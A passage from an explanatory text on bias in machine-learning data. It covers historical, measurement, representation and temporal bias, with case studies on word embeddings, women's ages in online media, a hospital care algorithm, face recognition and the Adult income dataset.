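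A further test by Garg and colleagues casts doubt on whether embeddings are a record of employment. Online workers rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. These ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the embedding, against 41 per cent for the actual share of women in the same occupations. In a regression that included both, only the ratings remained a significant predictor. The researchers acknowledge that the raters may not represent the US population, but the result suggests that the text reflects what people believe about jobs more closely than who does them.

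Other associations can't be checked against employment figures. In text from 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with white surnames, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive". The 1910 embedding reflects reasonably accurately how writers at the time described Asian people, but those descriptions were false.

This is valuable to historians. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Stanford News (2018) that embeddings could serve as "a microscope" for historical changes in stereotypes. In a product, the same numbers may do harm. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) describes a hypothetical search engine that uses an embedding to find computer scientists. If the embedding ties the field more closely to men, women become harder to find, which could widen the existing gap. Caliskan and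 colleagues found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. A simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words would therefore score a review higher if it mentioned an actor with a European-American name than one with an African-American name. Both harms are hypothetical, and neither example documents a product that harmed people.

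The associations also appear in languages other than English. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the same kind of test to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. It found stronger gender stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries.

### Women's ages in online media

Online images and videos can misrepresent the world, unlike the records in the payroll and nurse examples, which are assumed to be accurate. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women appear younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no clear difference between the ages of working men and women.

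The researchers took 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a lexical database of English. They collected the top 100 Google images for each word, along with images from searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor". Three people independently judged the sex of each face and placed its age in one of seven bands, such as 25–34. To check that the judges' own stereotypes had not skewed the ages, the researchers added photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public, and collections in which software had estimated the ages. Women were younger than men in every source. The table lists a selection.

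| Source | How the age was determined | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|
| Google Images, ordinary searches | Human judges | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia images of the same kinds of people | Human judges | 0.71 of an age band |
| IMDb, a film database | Birth dates | 6.5 years |
| Google Images of celebrities | Birth dates | 5.35 years |
| Wikipedia pages of celebrities | Birth dates | 3.27 years |
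| UTK, faces from across the web | Software | 5.12 years |

Videos followed the same pattern. In a collection of YouTube clips of celebrities, 33 per cent of women counted as young, compared with 20 per cent of men.

To compare the images with reality, the researchers matched 867 of their words to occupations in the US census. The census does not publish ages by sex for single occupations, so they compared whole industries. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year they examined from 2019 to 2023, but in Google's images of the same industries, the men were older. In management, the images exaggerated the age gap. Figures for single occupations would be stronger evidence, since the mix of jobs in Google's results may differ from the mix in an industry. But that difference would have to be large to reverse the age gap in three of the five industries.

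The nine language models had learned a similar association from text. They ranged from early word embeddings to GPT-4, with training data collected between 2013 and 2023. The main analysis used GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model whose weights are public. The researchers placed each of the 3,495 words on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. The correlation between the two was 0.87, so words the model linked with men were very often also linked with old age.

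The researchers tested whether images affect beliefs in an experiment with 459 Americans. Some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations, uploaded one, and estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded one of a man for the same occupation. Control participants, who searched for things like apples and guitars, gave estimates in between.

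The last test concerned hiring. In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o mini, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most requests gave the applicant one of 32 names, half female and half male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less experience. The researchers then asked the model to score every résumé from 1 to 100.

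Older applicants received higher scores, as expected, since they tended to have more experience. Men's scores rose with age by about 0.04 points a year more than women's. Over 30 years, the difference is just over one point out of 100, which would matter only where an employer ranks many similar applicants. Young women also scored higher than young men, so the disadvantage fell on older women and young men. Because the model scored résumés it had written itself, the test shows which assumptions it had learned but is weak evidence of how it would treat real applicants. Companies have since replaced the model with much stronger ones, to which these numbers may not apply.

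### Is a distorted record historical bias?

As a record of the workforce, the images are inaccurate, because a random sample of photographs of American workers would show little or no overall age gap between women and men. An image model meant to depict typical workers would have representation bias because older women are missing from its data, and better sampling would help.

The ages in the celebrity photographs, by contrast, are correct, and the gap probably reflects whom the film industry hires and promotes. If those practices are unjust, a model trained on the photographs has historical bias in the same sense as the payroll model.

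Text is the hardest case because developers train a language model to predict what people write, so the writing itself is what the training data should represent. A perfect sample of everything online would presumably still link women with youth. On this view the association is historical bias, although the inequality is in how people write about women, not in women's ages. Suresh and Guttag use word embeddings as their example of historical bias, which supports this reading, especially since Garg and colleagues found that embeddings follow stereotypes more closely than employment.

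The classification therefore depends on what the developer uses the data for. This makes language models difficult to deal with, because one model has many uses. An employer who uses a model to score applicants treats associations that accurately record what people wrote as evidence about real people. They are a poor substitute for such evidence, so the problem is close to measurement bias.

### Health costs and health needs

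The best-known example of measurement bias is an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied similar tools to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers seldom get.

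The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care, which was easier to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

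Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58 per cent more active chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12 per cent more. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, attribute the lower spending on Black patients relative to their illness to systemic racism that had impeded their access to treatment. An algorithm that predicted costs well would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

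The cost figures may have been correct to the dollar. Like the payroll, they accurately recorded spending in an unequal system, but they were a poor measure of the need for health care, and the error differed by race. An unjust history can thus cause measurement bias as well as historical bias, and an analyst can't tell which of the two is present just from knowing that the history was unjust.

They differ in whether a better measure would help, and here it did. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the problem on data from more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target. Predicting a combination of costs and chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. The payroll has no comparable correction because it already records salaries perfectly.

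Perfect data on illness would still show an inequality, because the Black patients in the sample were sicker. If worse access to care is part of the reason, that inequality is as unjust as the gap in spending. But a model that reproduced it would direct more help to Black patients, so it would not have historical bias in Suresh and Guttag's sense unless it caused some other harm.

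## Representation bias in sampling

The developers of the hospital algorithm could correct it with a better target because they already had data on thousands of Black patients. With representation bias, by contrast, a model works worse for a group because the training data under-represent it. (In video research the same term usually means that a dataset lets a model recognise actions from one kind of cue, such as the background.)

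### How a group comes to be under-represented

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways representation bias can arise. In one, developers collect data from a population other than the one the model will be used on. For example, records that represent Boston well may not suit a model for Indianapolis. A bank's old loan files have the same problem because they omit the applicants it refused.

Developers may also sample the right population unevenly. A model of an infectious disease should cover all adults, but medical data may exist only for people who seemed ill enough to need further screening. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a survey of teenage drug use that covers only high schools and so misses dropouts and home-schooled teenagers.

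Finally, a group may be rare. Suppose a medical dataset covers adults aged 18 to 40, and 5 per cent of them are pregnant. A perfect random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 pregnant people. Even if doctors use the model on exactly this population, Suresh and Guttag expect it to be less reliable for pregnant patients, because it had less data about them to learn from. Shahbazi and colleagues add that random sampling cannot help a group that is a minority in the population. Random sampling may also leave very few people in some subgroups, such as pregnant people near the top of the age range.

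This last case is easy to miss because the sample is representative. An auditor who compares the dataset with a census will notice if rural customers are 2 per cent of the file and 20 per cent of the country, but will find pregnant people in the correct proportion. There are two ways a representative sample can still produce a worse model for a minority.

### Too few examples to learn from

Suppose 60 per cent of taxi drivers in group A, and the same share in group B, repay their loans. The lender's file holds 45 drivers from group A and 5 from group B, and for each group the model predicts whichever outcome is more common among that group's drivers in the file. The best prediction for both groups is repayment, which is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

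With only five examples, chance can easily hide this. In about 32 of every 100 such files, most of the five drivers from group B will have defaulted. The model then predicts default for every taxi driver in group B and is wrong for about 60 per cent of them. Most of the 45 drivers from group A will have defaulted in only about 9 of every 100 files. Averaged over many files, the error rate is about 42 per cent for group A and 46 per cent for group B, although the two groups behave identically.

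In a larger file with 4,500 drivers from group A and 500 from group B, misleading majorities almost disappear, even though group B still makes up a tenth of the file.

### Outvoted by the majority

More data of the same kind does not help when one rule must serve two groups that need different rules. Suppose most people in group A are employees and most in group B are self-employed. Rule 1 approves applicants with a steady monthly income, and rule 2 approves those who rarely overdraw their accounts. The error rates in this example are invented.

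| | Error in group A | Error in group B | Average if B is 10% of the data | Average if B is 40% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Rule 2 | 15% | 10% | 14.5% | 13% |

Empirical risk minimisation selects the rule with the lowest average error on the training data. When group B makes up 10 per cent of the data, rule 1 makes 75 errors per 1,000 people and rule 2 makes 145, so training selects rule 1. Group B then has an error rate of 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under rule 2.

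If $b$ is group B's share of the data, the two rules have the same average error when

$$5(1-b) + 30b = 15(1-b) + 10b,$$

which gives $b = 1/3$. Above one third, training selects rule 2, and group A has the higher error rate instead.

Whether the data has too few examples of a group depends mainly on how many of its members are included, but whether the rest of the data outweighs them depends on their share. Increasing the dataset to a million records while keeping that share at 10 per cent would only make the choice of rule 1 more certain.

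The conflict disappears if the model can apply rule 1 to group A and rule 2 to group B, which would bring the average error down to 5.5 per cent. To do this, the features must indicate who belongs to which group, the model must be flexible enough to combine the two rules, and the training data must contain enough members of group B to learn their rule. Training a separate model for each group can bring back the shortage of examples. In preliminary tests, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found that this raised the error rates for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's data.

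### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues developed a way to separate these causes. They imagine repeating the training many times on fresh samples of the same size, and divide the average error for group $a$ into three parts:

$$\bar\gamma_a = \bar N_a + \bar B_a + \bar V_a$$

The noise $\bar N_a$ comes from outcomes that even the best possible prediction from the available features would get wrong. The bias $\bar B_a$ measures how far the model's typical prediction across those training samples lies from the best possible one. Bias in this technical sense is a property of the model rather than the data. The variance $\bar V_a$ measures how much the predictions change from one training sample to the next. The three terms are plain averages under squared error, but the noise and variance terms need weights when predictions are scored only as right or wrong.

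Predictions for the taxi drivers in group B have high variance, which more examples reduce. Predictions for the self-employed applicants have high bias, because training selects the wrong rule for them every time. A gap can also come from noise, if the recorded features predict the outcome better for one group than for another. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors unless it uses additional information or predicts less accurately than the best possible model. Adding more people to the data does not change this, but recording more about each person might.

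They tested the idea on the Adult income dataset, which has 32,561 records, about a third of them from women. The model failed to identify 45 per cent of the women who earned more than $50,000 and 39 per cent of the men who did. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, this gap shrank by 40 per cent, so a lack of data had caused much of it. But their fitted curves suggest that even with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain, along with a gap of about 8 points in how often the model wrongly predicted a high income.

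Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 per cent of high-earning women and 16 per cent of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the recorded features may explain men's salaries in these jobs better than women's. If so, recording more detail about each job would improve the model's predictions for women more than adding records would.

### A group's own count and the total

Data about one group can also help a model with another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that includes this effect. If the training set has $n$ examples, of which $n_g$ come from group $g$, the expected error for that group is roughly

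$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term falls as the group's own count grows, and the second falls as the total grows, regardless of which groups the additional people belong to. The constant $\delta_g$ is the error that remains however much data is added. If groups are irrelevant to the prediction, $\sigma_g$ is zero and only the total matters. If data from other groups don't help, $\tau_g$ is zero and only the group's own count matters.

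According to the formula, sampling each group in proportion to its size usually does not maximise overall accuracy. Suppose group B is 10 per cent of the population, $p$ is 1, and the groups have the same $\sigma$. For a training set of fixed size, the average error is lowest when group B makes up 25 per cent of the data. Compared with a proportional sample, the part of the error that depends on a group's own count falls by 60 per cent for group B and rises by 20 per cent for group A, and its weighted average falls by 20 per cent. The average falls because examples have diminishing returns, so an additional example reduces error more for a group that has few.

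Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data in five datasets while keeping the total size fixed. In a set of skin photographs, overall error rose sharply when patients aged 55 or older made up less than a fifth of the training data. At intermediate shares, overall error changed little in all five datasets, but the error for each group could change considerably. A developer may therefore be able to improve results for a minority group with little increase in overall error.

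The groups also differed in how much their data helped the model with other groups. Photographs of older patients helped it with younger ones, but the reverse effect was close to zero. For the book reviews, online course records and income data, the fitted curves depended more on the total number of examples than on the number from the group itself.

The formula describes general trends better than it predicts exact numbers. The researchers used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to estimate the best mix for a new training set of 40,000. Across ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent. The formula also does not account for a group being outvoted. It implies that a group's error approaches the same limit whatever the group's share, but in the two-rule example the limit is 30 per cent when the share is below one third and 10 per cent when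 it is above.

### Where the photographs come from

Some of the best-known evidence of representation bias concerns geography. ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs, first appeared in 2009 and became a standard training set for image recognition. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and accompanying text to estimate where its photographs came from. In a release of 14 million images, about 45 per cent of those they could place came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. They could place about 2 million of the 9 million images in another collection, Open Images, and 32 per cent of these came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2 per cent from India.

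The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures of bridegrooms from their own community. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures as chain mail, a kind of armour. A model trained on Open Images recognised bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less consistently than those from the United States and Australia.

This is suggestive, but Shankar and colleagues did not retrain either model on a different mix of countries, so they could not isolate the effect of the training data. In addition, their ImageNet model was trained on a smaller version of the dataset, with 1.2 million images, and they did not measure where those images came from. Suresh and Guttag apply the percentages to that smaller version.

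A dataset's labels can leave out part of the world. ImageNet has 25 categories that each correspond to a single bird species. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 60 per cent of these species live in the United States, which has 8.4 per cent of the world's bird species. Adding more photographs from Africa would not teach a model to name an African bird that has no category in the dataset.

Newer image collections are also uneven. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a set of photographs created at Sony AI for testing models, and compares its geographic makeup with that of other image collections. The percentages for COCO, MIAP and FACET are estimates.

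| Region | COCO | MIAP | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 44.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 11.4% | 14.3% | 36.2% | 40.6% |
| Europe | 34.2% | 36.2% | 49.8% | 4.4% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| North America | 48.3% | 42.8% | 7.7% | 6.0% |

FHIBE doesn't match the world's population either. Its creators gave extra weight to regions that other collections neglect, which helps a test set reveal problems there.

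### Experiments that change the mix

To learn whether a group's share causes a gap, researchers can change the share and hold everything else constant. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) did this with a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The researchers trained models to detect 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and hernia, on sets that were 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent female. All the sets had the same number of images, and the male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

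Performance was measured as the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a disease than to a random patient without it. Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and vice versa. Even when the smaller group made up 25 per cent of the data, its average result across the diseases was significantly worse than with a balanced set. Models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone, although the balanced set had half as many images of that sex. This fits the pattern of diminishing returns. The general result also held for a second X-ray collection and two other types of neural network.

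Later work shows that raising a group's share of the training data does not always improve results for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) cite two studies of medical images in which results for women stayed constant, or sometimes got worse, as the share of women rose. In their own experiments, they took models already trained on a random sample and trained them further on sets of fixed size, with one group's share ranging from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. For chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate on older patients whether this further training included only older patients or none. But for photographs of skin, leaving out the images from one source made the model almost 10 per cent less accurate on that source.

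Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's poor initial performance on it predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share of the further training data. For example, X-ray patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the original sample, but increasing their share in the further training did not improve the model's results for them.

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents its members differently from those of other groups. They trained a model to classify red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so the model processed red and green digits in much the same way, and training it further on green digits alone did not harm its accuracy on red ones. Digits under five look different from larger digits, and accuracy on them fell sharply when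 the further training left them out. Across the real datasets, the model's performance on groups also depended more on their share of the data when its representations of them were further apart.

These results do not contradict the earlier X-ray experiment. Larrazabal and colleagues' male-only models had never been trained on women's X-rays, whereas Alloula and colleagues' models had usually been trained on every group before the mix changed. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large. They also warn that their groups were broad, so the balance between smaller ethnic groups might matter even if the balance between white and non-white patients does not.

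Results for text also vary. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings in book reviews. Its squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and their analysis suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented sex might remove the gap. Alloula and colleagues, however, found that online comments from before and after 2017 were about as similar inside their model as two random halves of the data. They leave for future research whether the same measurement can help developers choose the mix of languages for a large language model. Their explanation suggests that a language's share of the data matters, particularly if it has few close relatives there, because languages differ far more than comments from neighbouring years.

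### Tests on faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial programs that classify faces as male or female failed on dark-skinned women, which testing on the Adience and IJB-A collections had hidden. Because the two collections were test data, their make-up does not show what the companies used for training. The companies' response is more informative. According to Rolf and colleagues, they collected more data on the groups with high error rates, and often improved overall accuracy as well. But they may have changed their models at the same time.

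FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, with detailed notes on their appearance and surroundings that help researchers examine where such errors come from. Xiang and colleagues used it to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two photographs show the same person. Older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the groups with the worst results. The pattern varied between models, though, and one face detector did best on women with light skin and African ancestry.

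The causes given in the notes were often narrower than sex or age. Models that compare faces were less accurate for women, which the researchers traced to greater variety in women's hairstyles. One face detector did worse on men, partly because some of them were bald. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Under-representation may still be involved, because bald men could be rare in the training data even if men are not. In that case, adding photographs of men with full heads of hair would help little.

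Face recognition software scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. NIST reported in 2019 that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, explains that the two errors tend to have different causes. False positives can differ between groups even in excellent photographs, and one possible reason is that the training data under-represented a group. False negatives depend strongly on photo quality. Poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people can cause them.

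The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's face recognition software, which police were using to search the Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, in which staff searched for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 police photographs. The results depended heavily on the match threshold.

| Result | White | Asian | Black |
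|---|---|---|---|
| False positives at a threshold of 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| False positives at a threshold of 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct identifications at a threshold of 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The make-up of the police photographs is unlikely to explain this difference, because NPL used about 30,000 photographs for each combination of sex and ethnic group. Asian volunteers had many false positives at the lower threshold and the most correct identifications at the higher one, which would happen if the software generally gave Asian faces higher similarity scores. Under-representation in the training data could cause such a shift, but testing the finished software cannot establish that it did. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced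 bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

False matches in face recognition can do serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a US company whose store staff acted on false matches, confronting customers and in one case searching an 11-year-old girl. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

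### When a gap has another cause

A model can perform poorly on a group for reasons other than a shortage of data. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4 per cent of the total and white patients made up 71 per cent. There were more Black patients than Hispanic patients, and the two groups died at nearly the same rate, but the model's error rates for them were very different.

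In the income data, the model was wrong more often about men, who were the majority. Chen and colleagues estimated that even the best possible predictor would misclassify 10 to 19 per cent of men and 4 to 7 per cent of women. The features left more uncertainty about men's incomes, so adding more men to the training data would not have closed the gap.

Faulty labels can have a similar effect, as in the hiring model whose results did not change when its developer added more women. Test conditions can even reverse the apparent direction of an accuracy gap. When Xiang and colleagues tested software that detects people in photographs, it was more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE and for lighter-skinned people on FACET. Poses and partly hidden bodies affected the results. Among FHIBE photographs showing most of the body, one detector's accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

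## Temporal bias in ageing data

A dataset can cover every group well on the day someone collects it and still become a poor guide to the people a model later meets. This is temporal bias, the distortion that arises when populations or behaviour change over time. Olteanu and colleagues defined the term for research on social media, but it fits any model that learns from one period and makes predictions in another. (In research on video search, the term has a different meaning.)

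Even recent data can be out of date. Olteanu and colleagues describe seasonal patterns and sudden events as well as slow trends. For example, a lender that trains a model on December's applications may get different applicants in June. Some datasets also change after collection. Olteanu and colleagues cite a finding that users later deleted about 2.4 per cent of the tweets from one week in 2013. A researcher who downloads an old collection of tweets again will therefore get a slightly different dataset.

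### Three kinds of change

Let $X$ stand for the recorded features and $Y$ for the outcome. Between training and use, there can be a change in who appears, $P(X)$, in how common the outcome is, $P(Y)$, or in what the features say about the outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$. One formula connects them:

$$P(Y) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(Y \mid x)$$

The outcome therefore cannot become more or less common unless at least one of the other two has changed.

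Suppose first that the lender starts advertising to students, so $P(X)$ changes, but people with any given features repay as often as before. A model that had learned the correct probability for every kind of applicant would remain accurate. Errors can rise if the training data contained few students, or if the model applies one rule to everyone. In the earlier example of two competing rules, training selected the one that suited group A because group B made up only 10 per cent of the data. If group B grows to 40 per cent of applicants and nobody's behaviour changes, that rule's average error doubles.

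In a recession, $P(Y)$ changes. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who default have an overdraft, compared with 20 per cent of people who repay, and that a recession alters neither figure. When 10 per cent of borrowers default, the risk for an applicant with an overdraft is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 25\%.$$

When 20 per cent default, the same calculation gives 43 per cent. The old model underestimates the risk but still ranks applicants in the right order. The lender can correct its scores if it knows the new overall default rate, because defaulters look the same as before.

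That correction fails when a feature's relationship to the outcome changes. In the earlier example, driving a taxi first predicted repayment and later predicted default. The overall default rate does not show which occupations have become more or less risky, so the lender needs recent records that include outcomes. These take time to arrive, since the result of a five-year loan may not be known for five years.

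### When an outdated model is unfair

Suppose that when the lender trains its model, 10 per cent of borrowers in group A default and 20 per cent in group B. The model can tell the groups apart but has no other useful information, so it predicts that each borrower's risk is their group's default rate. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15 per cent, which means everyone in group B. This is hard on the four in five who would have repaid, but the predictions are correct.

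Five years later, 10 per cent of people in each group would default. The old model still predicts 20 per cent for group B, so the lender still refuses everyone in that group, although they are now as likely to repay as the people it approves. The selection-rate gap is still 100 percentage points, so an auditor who tracked only that gap would miss the change.

The lender may miss it too. It has made no loans to group B for five years, so it has no repayment records to show that the risk has fallen. Retraining on its recent loans would not help, because they all went to group A.

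A change that affects both groups equally may not cause such damage, but this depends on the cutoff. In every row of the table, the old model approves group A and refuses group B.

| Change since training | True risk in A | True risk in B | What an up-to-date model would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's risk falls by 10 points | 10% | 10% | Approve both |
| Both fall by 3 points | 7% | 17% | Approve A, refuse B |
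| Both fall by 6 points | 4% | 14% | Approve both |
| Both rise by 6 points | 16% | 26% | Refuse both |

In the second row, the old model overstates everyone's risk by three points but makes the same decisions as an up-to-date model would. In the third, both groups improve equally, but the old model harms only group B, because only its risk has crossed the cutoff. In the last, the old model favours group A by approving loans that the lender's own rule should now deny. A change over time in how fairly a model treats groups is sometimes called fairness drift.

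### Reoffending in Washington State

*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates temporal bias with Washington State's Offender Accountability Act. This 1999 law required the state's Department of Corrections to classify people convicted of felonies by their risk of reoffending and the harm they had done, and to concentrate staff on the higher categories. According to the review, reoffending rates changed noticeably after the Act, which introduced a new prediction tool, and the tool's training data were a poor basis for predicting later reoffending. The state's own evaluations confirm that reoffending changed but describe the tool differently.

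*Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (Washington State Institute for Public Policy, 2007) describes a tool that predicts reoffending from age, sex and criminal record. The institute built it using 308,423 cases of people who left custody or began supervision between 1986 and March 2000, then tested it on 51,648 cases from 2001 and 2002. The chance that a reoffender scored higher than a non-reoffender fell only from 0.756 to 0.742 for any felony, and from 0.745 to 0.732 for violent felonies. Some drop would be normal even if nothing had changed over time, because the first figure in each pair comes from the cases used to build the tool.

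The department started using this tool in August 2008. Under the Act, it had first used a 54-question survey, which was less accurate, at 0.64 to 0.66. To improve it, the institute proposed adding more information about past convictions. It did not blame the age of the survey's data.

The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (2010) reports these changes, following each year's group for three years. About 30 per cent of the 1991 group had a new felony conviction in that time, compared with 37 per cent of the 2005 group. The institute attributes most of the rise to a change in who was in the system, or $P(X)$. Among people leaving prison, for instance, the average predicted risk of a new felony was 42 per cent before the Act took full effect in 2002 and 51 per cent afterwards. King and Elderbroom's *Improving Recidivism as a Performance Measure*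 (2014), the source Barr and colleagues cite, also attributes the rise to a riskier population rather than to the Act.

From 2002, however, people reoffended less than their records predicted. The institute estimated that 12 per cent of the 2005 group would have had a new violent felony conviction under earlier conditions, but 10 per cent did. This is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, since people with the same record now had a lower risk. A tool can still rank people well after such a change while overstating the risk of most of them, so the small loss of accuracy in the 2007 test does not rule out temporal bias.

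The institute could not determine why reoffending fell below expectations. Other laws changed in the same years, and a drop in convictions may mean that people commit fewer crimes or that officers discover fewer because they supervise people less closely. Some results fit the explanation based on supervision. Among people sentenced directly to community supervision, the highest-risk class had more new felony convictions than expected (42 per cent against 37) and the lowest-risk class had fewer (23 against 28). But drug convictions did not follow this pattern, and the institute judged the evidence ambiguous.

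One feature of the tool, its count of how often people have violated the terms of their sentence or supervision, changed in meaning after the Act took effect. Recorded violations fell sharply, which the institute thought probably reflected the department's practice and data entry, since behaviour was unlikely to have changed so suddenly. It left violations out of the risk scores in its evaluation. A clean record from 2004 was weaker evidence of good conduct than one from 1998. This is temporal bias that arises through measurement, and a developer who looked only at the recorded numbers could mistake the fall for an improvement in behaviour.

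The Washington case therefore shows change over time, but it does not show that an outdated tool treated a group unfairly, because the 2010 evaluation did not compare how far reoffending had fallen below expectations in different racial groups. The case also shows that labels can take years to arrive. The 2007 tool predicted convictions within three years, and the institute allowed another year for the courts to reach a verdict, so it could not use outcomes for anyone released after 2002 to develop a tool in 2006.

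### Adult and its replacement

US census surveys provide more direct evidence about fairness over time. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult dataset to the 1994 Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. They then rebuilt the dataset from the original records, replacing the label for whether someone earned more than $50,000 with exact incomes.

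That threshold was high in 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It lay at the 76th percentile for the whole population, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them, and its high accuracy can hide errors about those who earn more. A standard model was 92.7 per cent accurate for women and 85 per cent accurate overall, but the model that Chen and colleagues trained on Adult missed nearly half of the high-earning women.

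When Ding and colleagues moved the income threshold, the gaps between groups changed considerably, and so did the effects of methods for reducing them. Equalising the groups' selection rates reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A result from Adult may therefore depend on where $50,000 fell in the 1994 income distribution.

The $50,000 threshold in the Adult dataset now falls at a different point in the income distribution. About 37 per cent of people earn more than that in the 2018 data that Ding and colleagues offer as a replacement, compared with about 24 per cent in Adult's 1994 data. The two surveys select people somewhat differently, but wages and prices have also risen while the threshold has stayed the same. A model trained on Adult would probably predict too few high incomes today, even if the ranking of people by income had not changed.

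The replacement has five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance, and draws on the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. It has separate data for each state and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can train a model on one year or state and test it on another.

Ding and colleagues trained an income model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the selection-rate gap between groups hardly changed. The same was true after they applied three methods for reducing the gap, so a model that gave the groups equal selection rates in 2014 still did so in 2018.

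Moving a model between states had much less predictable effects. Its accuracy and its selection-rate gap could each rise or fall. A model adjusted to select at equal rates in one state might not do so in another. Even when Ding and colleagues trained and tested within a single state, equalising the rates lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent in some states and by nearly 5 per cent in others.

The stability over time is evidence against assuming that an ageing model must become less fair, but the evidence is limited because it covers only four years, none of which included a recession. As the loan example shows, a gap can also stay constant while the reasons for it disappear. Ding and colleagues do not establish why their measures varied more between states than between years.

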